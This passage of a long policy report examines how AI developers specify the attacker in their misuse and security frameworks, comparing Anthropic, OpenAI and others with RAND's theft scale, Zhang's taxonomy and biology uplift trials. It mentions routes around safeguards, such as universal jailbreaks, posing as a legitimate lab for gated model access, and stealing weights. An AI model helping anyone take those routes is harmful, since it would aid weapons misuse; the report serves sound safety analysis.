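Magic, a start-up developing AI for programmers, gave the fullest description of a misuser. Its 2024 policy describes a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could design a test around this attacker because the policy specifies the attacker's skill, time and budget. Amazon describes a cyber attacker with an "undergraduate level understanding" of offensive operations but doesn't specify a budget or deadline. Its attacker for chemical, biological and similar weapons is "a non-subject matter expert", a category that includes almost everyone.

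Other developers rely on labels. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" without defining a medium level of resources. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either kind of misuse. Zhang also found less information about who might seek radiological or nuclear weapons than about who might seek chemical and biological ones.

A developer whose policy leaves out details about the attacker may describe the attacker more fully in an internal document or in a system card, the report that a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. But someone who has only the policy cannot check whether the developer's tests suit that attacker.

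Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no descriptions of the misuser. Zhang points out that these companies are the most exposed after release.

### Five developers side by side

Anthropic has changed its wording since Zhang's survey, so its row in the table follows the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026. The other rows follow Zhang's extracts and give the date of each policy.

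| Developer and policy date | Attacker for chemical and biological weapons | Attacker for cyber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; a "well-resourced team" | None; the policy has no cyber threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors; "an expert" | "Unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
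| Meta, April 2026 | From "small cells" of low or moderate skill to a well-resourced, high-skilled group | Described through the work: what would take expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "Medium-skilled" (for example, STEM education); expert (PhD level) | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |

AI developers use different labels for attackers with similar backgrounds. Microsoft's example of a medium-skilled attacker is someone educated in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Anthropic's example of a *basic* technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree, and OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. The same chemistry graduate could be medium-skilled under Microsoft's description and a novice under OpenAI's, so a reader comparing the two companies' results might think they concerned different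 people.

These developers specify the attacker's education more clearly than any other attribute. Only Anthropic gives even a rough figure for the attacker's budget, and none of the five sets a deadline. The IAEA's model form for a design basis threat has a space for the number of attackers, but the closest these developers come to a number is words such as "cells" and "team".

Several of the same companies say they want realistic tests. Meta aims to model "competent, incentivized adversaries" and to consider what money, computing power, laboratories and restricted materials those adversaries could access. Microsoft wants its testers to extrapolate from the resources they used to those an attacker would have. OpenAI tries to approximate the high end of the effort it expects from attackers. Zhang objects that a test can be realistic only for a particular attacker, so without a clear description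 of that attacker, nobody can check whether the developer has met its own standard.

Developers have a reason to stay general, because precise instructions go out of date. In its early policy, Anthropic told evaluators to use 1 per cent of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, because new research could make specific methods obsolete. The change is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it makes the description of the attacker more important. An outsider could in principle check the old percentage, but checking the new requirement first means knowing whose effort the evaluators were trying to match.

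### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic doesn't say how much money, time or equipment these people have.

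CB-2 is more specific. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing a new weapon. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team that would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists could complete the whole project with the model instead. Footnotes explain most of these terms. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top international programmes, and the specialists number perhaps in the hundreds. The weapon could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

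In another footnote, Anthropic defines "otherwise" as meaning, for example, in a world where the best available AI dates from 2023. The baseline matters because uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they could do without it. If Anthropic compared each new model with last month's, many small improvements could add up to a large increase in danger without any single model appearing to add much. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry depends on how much a model helps a novice to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

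Each of Anthropic's thresholds pairs one kind of attacker with one kind of weapon. A well-funded team of scientists seeking a known weapon fits neither description exactly, although the safeguards Anthropic applies at CB-1 would also hinder such a team.

The attacker described in Anthropic's higher threshold has changed at least twice. When Anthropic introduced a second threshold in March 2025, the concern was "moderately resourced state programs", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). By April 2026, when Zhang read the policy, the example was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 2026 it has been a well-resourced team, with no mention of a state. Anthropic's one-line explanation for the May revision was that it would "better track the threat model of concern".

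Anyone can read these changes, whereas the NRC can strengthen or weaken the attacker in its withheld guidance without the public knowing. But Anthropic decides on the changes alone. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. There is no public comment period and no outside regulator.

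In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect a model against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards on many kinds of request, than through theft. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the decision itself and would have had to pay for the extra protection.

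### Which attacker must the safeguards stop?

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations cover stronger attackers than the plans do. At CB-1, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither its products nor the theft of its model would make a catastrophe caused by one person or a small group much more likely. At CB-2, even "well-resourced and -staffed" attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or to cause catastrophic harm with a stolen one. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to the fourth level published by the research organisation RAND.

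Anthropic's own plan for CB-2 is more modest than its industry-wide recommendations. It would apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, and would share information about the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the least careful companies setting the pace of development. This differs from a DBT, under which an American nuclear power company must be able to defeat the attacker the NRC specifies whether or not its competitors can.

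Anthropic would base its recommended level of security on the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible governance regime". It explains in its policy that parties inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models. The attacker's identity therefore matters as well as its abilities, as it does in the 1967 rule on enemies of the United States.

### Ruling a threshold out

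In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping state weapons programmes. It also warned, as quoted by Zhang, that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Stronger models followed, and Anthropic judged each of those described below to be under CB-2.

In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, again placed the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biology tests and had not improved on several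 weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. These weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

Anthropic's later tests of better models do not show that it resolved its doubts about Opus 4.6. The February statement was about state programmes. The later judgements, at least from Mythos 5 onwards, used the threshold as revised in May, which concerns a well-resourced team and depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. A model might speed up an existing state programme considerably without being able to replace its best scientist. Anthropic allowed for something similar when it said it expected significant uplift from Mythos 5, which it placed below the threshold.

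MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic based its decision mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the models failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Automated tests mattered less, and the reviewers knew of no new one for CB-2 since May 2026.

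The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, are an example of such evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them from the system card. Participants worked with the model on scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report to date had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how novel its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

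The model therefore saved a great deal of time but did not produce a workable plan. Fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, so participants who used the full 16 hours would have worked about seven and a half times faster than they could have alone. An attacker with millions of dollars and no deadline may gain little from saving a few weeks, but replacing a specialist it cannot recruit could decide whether the project succeeds. Anthropic's attention to judgement and feasibility suits the attacker it has described. The same results might look more worrying if the attacker were a small group with little time.

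Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but asked what score would have put it above. He described the assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes" and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, which states that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company has therefore described its attacker in some detail but has not specified what result would show that the attacker can succeed.

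Anthropic also controls who can use which version of the model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. An attacker could therefore try to get past Fable's safeguards or pose as a legitimate laboratory to get access to Mythos. A description based on education and money is of little use for assessing the second route, which mainly requires credentials.

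Evidence from actual use suggests that trained scientists, not just novices, deserve attention. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording does not establish that they meant to build a weapon, and the people a company catches may differ from those it misses.

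Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the 2026 threat assessment by the US intelligence agencies, which judged that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic gave its concern about such attackers as a reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic used a public summary to justify its own decision, whereas a nuclear regulator sees the classified assessments and uses them to produce a description of the threat that binds other organisations.

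OpenAI's decisions also depend on what it can rule out. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biology and chemistry among the areas it monitors for severe harm. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

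Adding protections when a risk cannot be ruled out is cautious, but it makes announcements of those protections hard to interpret as findings about an attacker. "We cannot rule out that this model helps a novice" may mean that novices did well in a trial, that the trial was too small to tell, or that nobody ran one.

### Official guidance

Public bodies have advised developers to describe the attacker but have left the description to them. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) recommends a five-step process in which a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and then decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The institute says it is "valuable" for the statement of requirements to include the attackers considered and any assumptions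 made.

The institute suggests turning a ban on malicious cyber attacks into a requirement that safeguards "must prevent users" from carrying them out. This requirement does not specify an attacker, so a safeguard would have to stop everyone, which no safeguard could do. If a developer limited the requirement to "users with no special skill in manipulating AI systems", a test could show whether it had been met. In its principles, the institute also asks developers to have third parties gather or assess some of the evidence. The principles do not cover the theft of models.

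American guidance is more detailed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of a voluntary guideline, NIST AI 800-1. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Under the draft, a developer should list "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that could follow. The developer should draw on real data, case studies or expert opinion for the list, record why it thinks the list covers enough, and plan for additions.

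One ability can need several attacker profiles. The draft's example is software that finds security flaws automatically, which a criminal organisation and a state might use differently. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, based on attackers' motives, their capacity, how many there may be and what other tools they already have.

Unlike a DBT, these profiles include the steps of an attack. The IAEA keeps attack scenarios out of the threat assessment and has companies work them out later. In the draft, NIST also asks developers to consider how many potential attackers exist, which a DBT does not record. NIST's approach could therefore reflect a rise in the number of potential attackers even if none of them became more capable.

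The draft also recommends that if evaluators have fewer resources than a real attacker, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting their results. When testing safeguards, the developer should compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's and make up for any shortfall, for example by giving the team extra access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts. The red team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker could. The developer should also record who was on the team, what they had to work with and how long they had. A reader could use these records to judge whether a reassuring result came from a strong safeguard or a weak red team.

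The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that a developer may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, that a fully realistic test could be dangerous or unethical, and that information about some threats is closely guarded. It suggested that government agencies could help by studying sensitive risks in classified settings. The draft does not supply a finished attacker profile that every developer must use, and following the draft is voluntary.

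### A duty to publish is not a government-set attacker

US state laws, unlike guidance, are compulsory, but they mainly regulate what developers disclose. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 requires developers to share how they govern AI and reduce its risks. Zhang finds that governments in general have so far mostly enforced transparency about misuse risks instead of prescribing technical measures.

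SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For weapons, the definition refers to a model that provides "expert-level assistance". That phrase describes the quality of the help but does not specify whether the person receiving it is a student or a professional, or what else they would need to use it.

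The developer fills this gap itself. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the frameworks it writes to comply with laws such as SB 53. Zhang found that both the voluntary policy and the company's *Frontier Compliance Framework* of March 2026 describe the attackers as people with basic technical backgrounds. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, such a description can gain some legal force. The developer can still revise it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

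New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This may help explain why these laws leave so much to the developer, since lawmakers started from frameworks in which companies had already set their own thresholds.

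A US nuclear power company also has to write a security plan, but the NRC can reject a plan that would not stop the attacker the NRC has specified. When an AI developer has a duty to publish a framework, a regulator can penalise it for having none or for not following it. But the regulator has no official attacker to compare the framework with, so it has little basis for objecting that the developer prepared for someone too weak.

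The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, comes closer to specifying the attacker. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to set a "security goal" stating which attackers their security should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, and it must take account of what the company's models can do now and may do later. These attackers might steal or tamper with a model, and they may differ from the people who would misuse it through an ordinary account. The code also lets each company decide how capable an attacker to prepare for. Under the heading of insiders, one company could prepare for a resentful contractor and another for a senior engineer working for a foreign government.

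## What graded scales of attackers have been published for AI?

A company that does not want to define its own attacker for the EU code can use one from a published scale. RAND ranks attackers who might steal a model on a single five-level scale. Zhang describes people who might misuse a model and gives each of them six separate ratings.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft, introduced a scale of operational capacity (OC) levels. Each level describes the people, skills, time, budget and existing infrastructure available for a single operation.

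| Level | People and expertise | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure and support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
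| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced information security professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure; an insider has much less, but already has access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and similar work | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover |
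| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people in similar fields, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus state help |

An OC5 operation can have a thousand times as many people as an OC2 operation and 100,000 times as much money. The OC2 attacker is one person who knows information security, while the OC5 team also includes specialists in physical operations and in getting information through people. The OC5 team may also know techniques that the public will not learn about for years, so a company could fix every publicly known flaw in its software and still be open to an OC5 attack.

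RAND ranks operations rather than the organisations that run them. It estimates that the leading countries can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5. The same intelligence agency might therefore mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND also points out that states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so a new operation may cost them far less than it would cost a newcomer, and two attackers could spend the same amount with very different results.

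An OC level does not specify how many attacks to expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an OC4 operation has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding against a particular company. If the company faced ten such independent operations, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

OC3 is unusual because it includes both a criminal group of ten professionals, who have money and skill but start with no access to the company, and an insider, such as a senior researcher, who has far fewer resources but already has access. RAND put them at the same level because defending against either would require a similar investment, although only some of the measures would be the same. A company claiming to be secure against OC3 has to be able to stop both.

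### From attackers to security levels

RAND matched each OC level with a security level (SL) of the same number. SL2, for example, is the protection a company would need to stop most OC2 operations. To work out what each level should require, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. The researchers listed 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights and, with the experts' help, scored how feasible each method was for each OC level, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

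Each defence generally went into the lowest security level at which the attack it counters was feasible, meaning the attack scored above 1. Eight of the attack methods scored 1 for all attackers up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company defending only against attackers up to OC3 would not need specific protection against those methods.

The security levels are cumulative. SL1 includes common measures such as multifactor authentication. At SL2, the company keeps its weights only on servers. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats, and SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights.

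RAND defines its security levels more cautiously as the attackers get stronger. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. The experts also disagreed more about what attackers at OC4 and OC5 could do than about weaker attackers. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, which leaves other experts with few cases to judge by.

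RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) keeps the five OC levels but applies them to another kind of theft, with new security levels for the techniques and know-how behind AI models. An employee can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation. The experts consulted for the report thought several methods were feasible even for an OC1 attacker, such as using exposed passwords or getting information from former employees. These methods succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so knowing the attacker's level helps little in deciding whether to guard against them.

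### What preparing for OC5 would involve

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe their attacker in almost the same terms as RAND's OC5. It is an operation comparable to 1,000 people who have state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, and who spend years and up to $1 billion. They wrote this draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

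Their main example of a company that might need this protection is one close to fully automating AI research. Its models could help build better models, so a state might want to steal them or stop a rival from having them. The company would keep the weights in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections. It would also physically limit how much data could leave an enclave, so a thief who got past the other defences still could not remove the weights. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff could enter the protected areas unescorted. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough to stop this attacker without government help.

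The draft is meant to prevent sabotage and disruption as well as theft, and to protect research and software as well as weights. Thiergart and colleagues make some building requirements depend on whether the company is worried only about theft or also about sabotage. The same 1,000 people with the same budget could therefore require different defences depending on their goal, which an OC level does not specify.

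### Why a theft scale is a poor fit for misuse

RAND limited its 2024 report to the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights, and explicitly excluded misuse through a developer's ordinary service. A customer who asks for help with an attack may know nothing about hacking, and a developer's ability to stop an OC3 operation is no evidence that its safeguards would stop that customer. The scale is even less relevant to open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights.

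The scale is also unsuited to measuring what an attacker could do with a model. It mostly covers the expertise of hackers and spies and has no entry for knowledge of biology or chemistry, so a scientist who knew a great deal about dangerous pathogens but nothing about hacking would rank near the bottom. A skilled thief might also be unable to use what they stole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them.

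Researchers have nevertheless applied RAND's OC scale to misuse. The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) include attackers ranging from an OC1 amateur to an OC3 crime syndicate. This is more reasonable than applying the scale to biology, because hacking skill matters both for stealing a model and for committing cybercrime. But the levels have already changed in meaning, with OC2 going from one person in RAND's scale to about one to three people in these risk models.

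The OC3 attackers in the risk models also differ in their methods and victims. For example, some use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, while others use it against large ones. The OC level describes only an attacker's resources, so the researchers had to specify the methods and victims themselves. RAND's scale also does not separately rate skill with AI, which can affect how much help a misuser gets from a model.

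### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang designed a taxonomy specifically for misuse, covering cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has six attributes, each with four or five tiers, 29 in total. Earlier schemes were only partly suitable. STIX, a format security teams use to share information about threats, has seven levels of attacker sophistication, but these are mainly labels for exchanging intelligence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated attackers' abilities in AI and biology separately, but only for biological misuse.

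| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication (S1–S5) | Skill at using and modifying AI models | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | Knowledge of the relevant field, such as hacking or biology, without AI | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity (C1–C5) | How people divide and coordinate the work | One person or a small cluster doing everything | An institution of 100 or more people |
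| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | Equipment and facilities the attacker can already use | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities |
| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | Money to acquire more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T1–T5) | Time spent on the objective, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang took most of the tiers from existing theories. The tiers for organisational capacity, for example, build on a study of 254 cases from a terrorism database. For money and time, Zhang used data on how much attackers spent and how long they took.

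Zhang based the money tiers mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all cost less than $50,000, the upper limit of F2. Zhang used other cases for the higher tiers. The September 11 attacks, which cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, are in F3 ($50,000 to $1 million). The Conti ransomware group is in F4 ($1 million to $10 million). The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, is in F5. Zhang also checked the boundaries against current prices for resources such as computing and laboratory space.

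Zhang calls F5 preliminary because there are few well-documented cases at that level. The tier has no upper limit, so it includes both Aum Shinrikyo and any attacker who could spend the $1 billion that RAND allows at OC5. The data on cheap plots show only what terrorists spent on the attacks they chose, and those who wanted a more ambitious weapon might have needed much more.

Zhang's treatment of time combined two sources that measure different things. A study of terrorism in the United States from 1980 to 2016 measured how long attackers prepared, although only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable information on this. About 5 per cent of those attackers planned for less than a day, and 98 per cent finished planning within three years. The security company Mandiant measured how long intruders were inside a computer network before someone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about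 42 per cent of intrusions lasted no more than a week.

Zhang acknowledges that Mandiant's figures leave out preparation and treats both sources as rough proxies. Mandiant's figures also depend on the defender, since a company with better monitoring would detect the same intruder sooner.

Zhang states that the middle half of the terrorism cases lasted from 20 to about 95 days, but Zhang's quartile boundaries (20, 95 and 285 days) put the middle half between 20 and 285 days. By those boundaries, more than a quarter of the plots took longer than six months and belong in T5. The taxonomy has two tiers for operations of a week or less but puts seven-month and three-year plots in the same tier. Zhang divided short operations more finely because AI might speed attacks up.

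### Reading a profile

Zhang gives a worked example of a small criminal group that wants to make money quickly. Its profile is [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2].

| Code | How Zhang defines the tier | How Zhang describes the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S3 | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around AI models | "Intermediate" fluency with AI |
| P2 | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow protocols | Limited knowledge of its targets |
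| C2 | Group: roughly four to twelve people under informal leadership | Five people under informal leadership |
| I3 | Dedicated: self-controlled, purpose-built infrastructure | Rented infrastructure and commercially available tools |
| F3 | Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million | Moderate financial resources |
| T2 | Expedient: one day to one week | Wants a near-term payoff |

The clearest mismatch is in infrastructure. Zhang defines I3 as infrastructure that the attackers own and operate. At I2, they can use restricted resources, but someone else controls their access and could withdraw it. The description seems closer to I2, because a company that rents out servers can cancel the contract. It might also fit I1, which includes computing power that anyone can buy. An evaluator could still argue for I3 if the group had built its own system on the rented machines and controlled it in practice. The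 choice could change a test, because Zhang wants evaluators to justify how the equipment they give participants matches the attacker's tier.

The AI skill rating is also doubtful, since "Intermediate" is Zhang's name for S2, not S3. Zhang's other worked example, a radicalised graduate researcher acting alone, has a similar problem. The profile rates the researcher S2, the level for people who run their own models, but the description mentions minimal experience beyond basic consumer interfaces, which would be S1.

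The knowledge rating mixes up two kinds of knowledge. P2 concerns knowledge of hacking in general, while the description concerns knowledge of particular targets. A group could know a great deal about hacking and nothing about its next victim. The definitions narrow the choice of tier, but even the person who wrote them needs judgement to assign one.

### One ladder or six ratings?

A graded scale makes it easier to specify an attacker, because a developer can write "OC3" in a policy and a reader can look up roughly what it means. RAND defines each level as including the capacities of all the levels below it, so a defence that can stop OC4 should also stop OC3.

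Profiles often have no such order. Zhang's graduate researcher, [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4], scores higher than the criminal group in knowledge and time but lower in everything else. Neither attacker is stronger overall, and a safeguard that stops one might not stop the other.

This difference is also the main argument for profiles, because many real attackers are stronger in some respects than in others. RAND concedes that it simplified several different features into one scale, and suggests that readers choose the level that fits best and adjust their defences if necessary. Zhang's criminal group doesn't fit either of the nearest levels well. Its five people and budget of up to $1 million put it somewhere between OC2 and OC3, but it works for a week or less, while RAND allows several weeks at OC2. A test at OC3 might give the group months that it would never use, and a test at OC2 might give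 it too little money.

The six attributes allow 12,500 possible profiles (5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5), compared with five OC levels. Many of these profiles are implausible, such as an institution of 100 people with less than $1,000, and the IAEA's advice to nuclear regulators to avoid unrealistic combinations would apply here. A developer could test its model against only a few of the plausible ones, and might choose attackers who make the model look safe. Zhang allows evaluators to specify a range, such as T1 to T3, which covers more attackers but gives less guidance about how long a test should last.

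Neither RAND nor Zhang reports a test in which several people independently rated the same attacker, so it is unclear how often they would agree. Raters have more opportunities to disagree on a profile than on a single overall level. If two raters had a 90 per cent chance of choosing the same tier for each of the six attributes, and those chances were independent, they would agree on the whole profile only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). However, they could see which attributes they disagreed about. With a single overall level, if one rater called the criminal group OC2 and another called it OC3, they might not realise that one was thinking about time and the other about money.

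Zhang supports the case for shared attributes with a study of six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. The correlations between their ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in which attributes the agencies chose accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence. A shared list of attributes could remove that part of the divergence, but the rest had other causes.

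### Validation and adoption

RAND has better evidence for its list of attack methods than for the boundaries between its levels. Its researchers looked for real cases of each method and disregarded expert opinions that known cases contradicted, but they set the boundaries by consulting experts. They did not test the security levels by building systems to each one and having teams of the specified size and budget attack them, so the claim that SL3 would stop an OC3 operation rests on expert judgement. RAND says its lists of security measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

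Zhang checked the taxonomy against thirteen published conditions for a good classification and concluded that it met them all. One condition was that the tiers within an attribute should be distinct, but a group of four people could be in either C1 or C2 by size. The conditions cover whether the categories are clear, complete and useful, so meeting them does not show that different people would apply the tiers consistently or that the tiers predict what an attacker could achieve.

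RAND's scale has had some influence on developers. Google DeepMind refers to OC3 in its policy when it discusses who might steal its models, and Anthropic uses RAND's fourth security level (SL4) as a reference point in its recommendations for the industry. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* contains a design for SL5 facilities. In an essay published by IFP, a think tank, researchers behind the original scale propose a national effort to reach SL5. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard, but according to its acknowledgements, they do not necessarily endorse all of it. These references, designs and proposals are voluntary, and they do not show that any company has reached SL5.

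Zhang's taxonomy is newer and still a proposal. Zhang completed it in June 2026 as a master's project at Tsinghua University, and recommends that developers use all six attributes in their safety policies and in their reports on new models. For now, a developer that wants an existing scale for describing misusers can extend RAND's scale to them, as the cybercrime risk models do, or be among the first to try Zhang's.

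## How does the choice of attacker change an uplift result?

In a human uplift trial, researchers recruit participants who resemble the attacker the evaluator has described, and randomly choose which of them can use AI models. If the group with models succeeds more often than the group without, by more than chance would explain, the models are probably the reason.

An uplift result applies to people like the participants, working under similar conditions. If researchers give chemistry undergraduates ten afternoons in a well-stocked laboratory, the attacker in that trial has that knowledge, time and equipment, whether or not the researchers say so. A trial can also give participants something a real attacker would lack, or deny them something a real attacker would have, such as a friend with a relevant degree.

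### Two trials of novices

Two trials published in February 2026 tested novices with the leading models of mid-2025, and their results seem to conflict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 participants on five laboratory tasks relevant to virology. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They worked alone, with no instructions beyond safety training. The control group could search the internet but could not use AI or ask anyone for help. The other group could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests.

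The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the control group did so (6.6 per cent), compared with four of the 77 with models (5.2 per cent). The measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut novices' success rate by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the control group's rate.

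Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the group with models to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in that group than in the control group reached the step. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after finding that completion rates were so low, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

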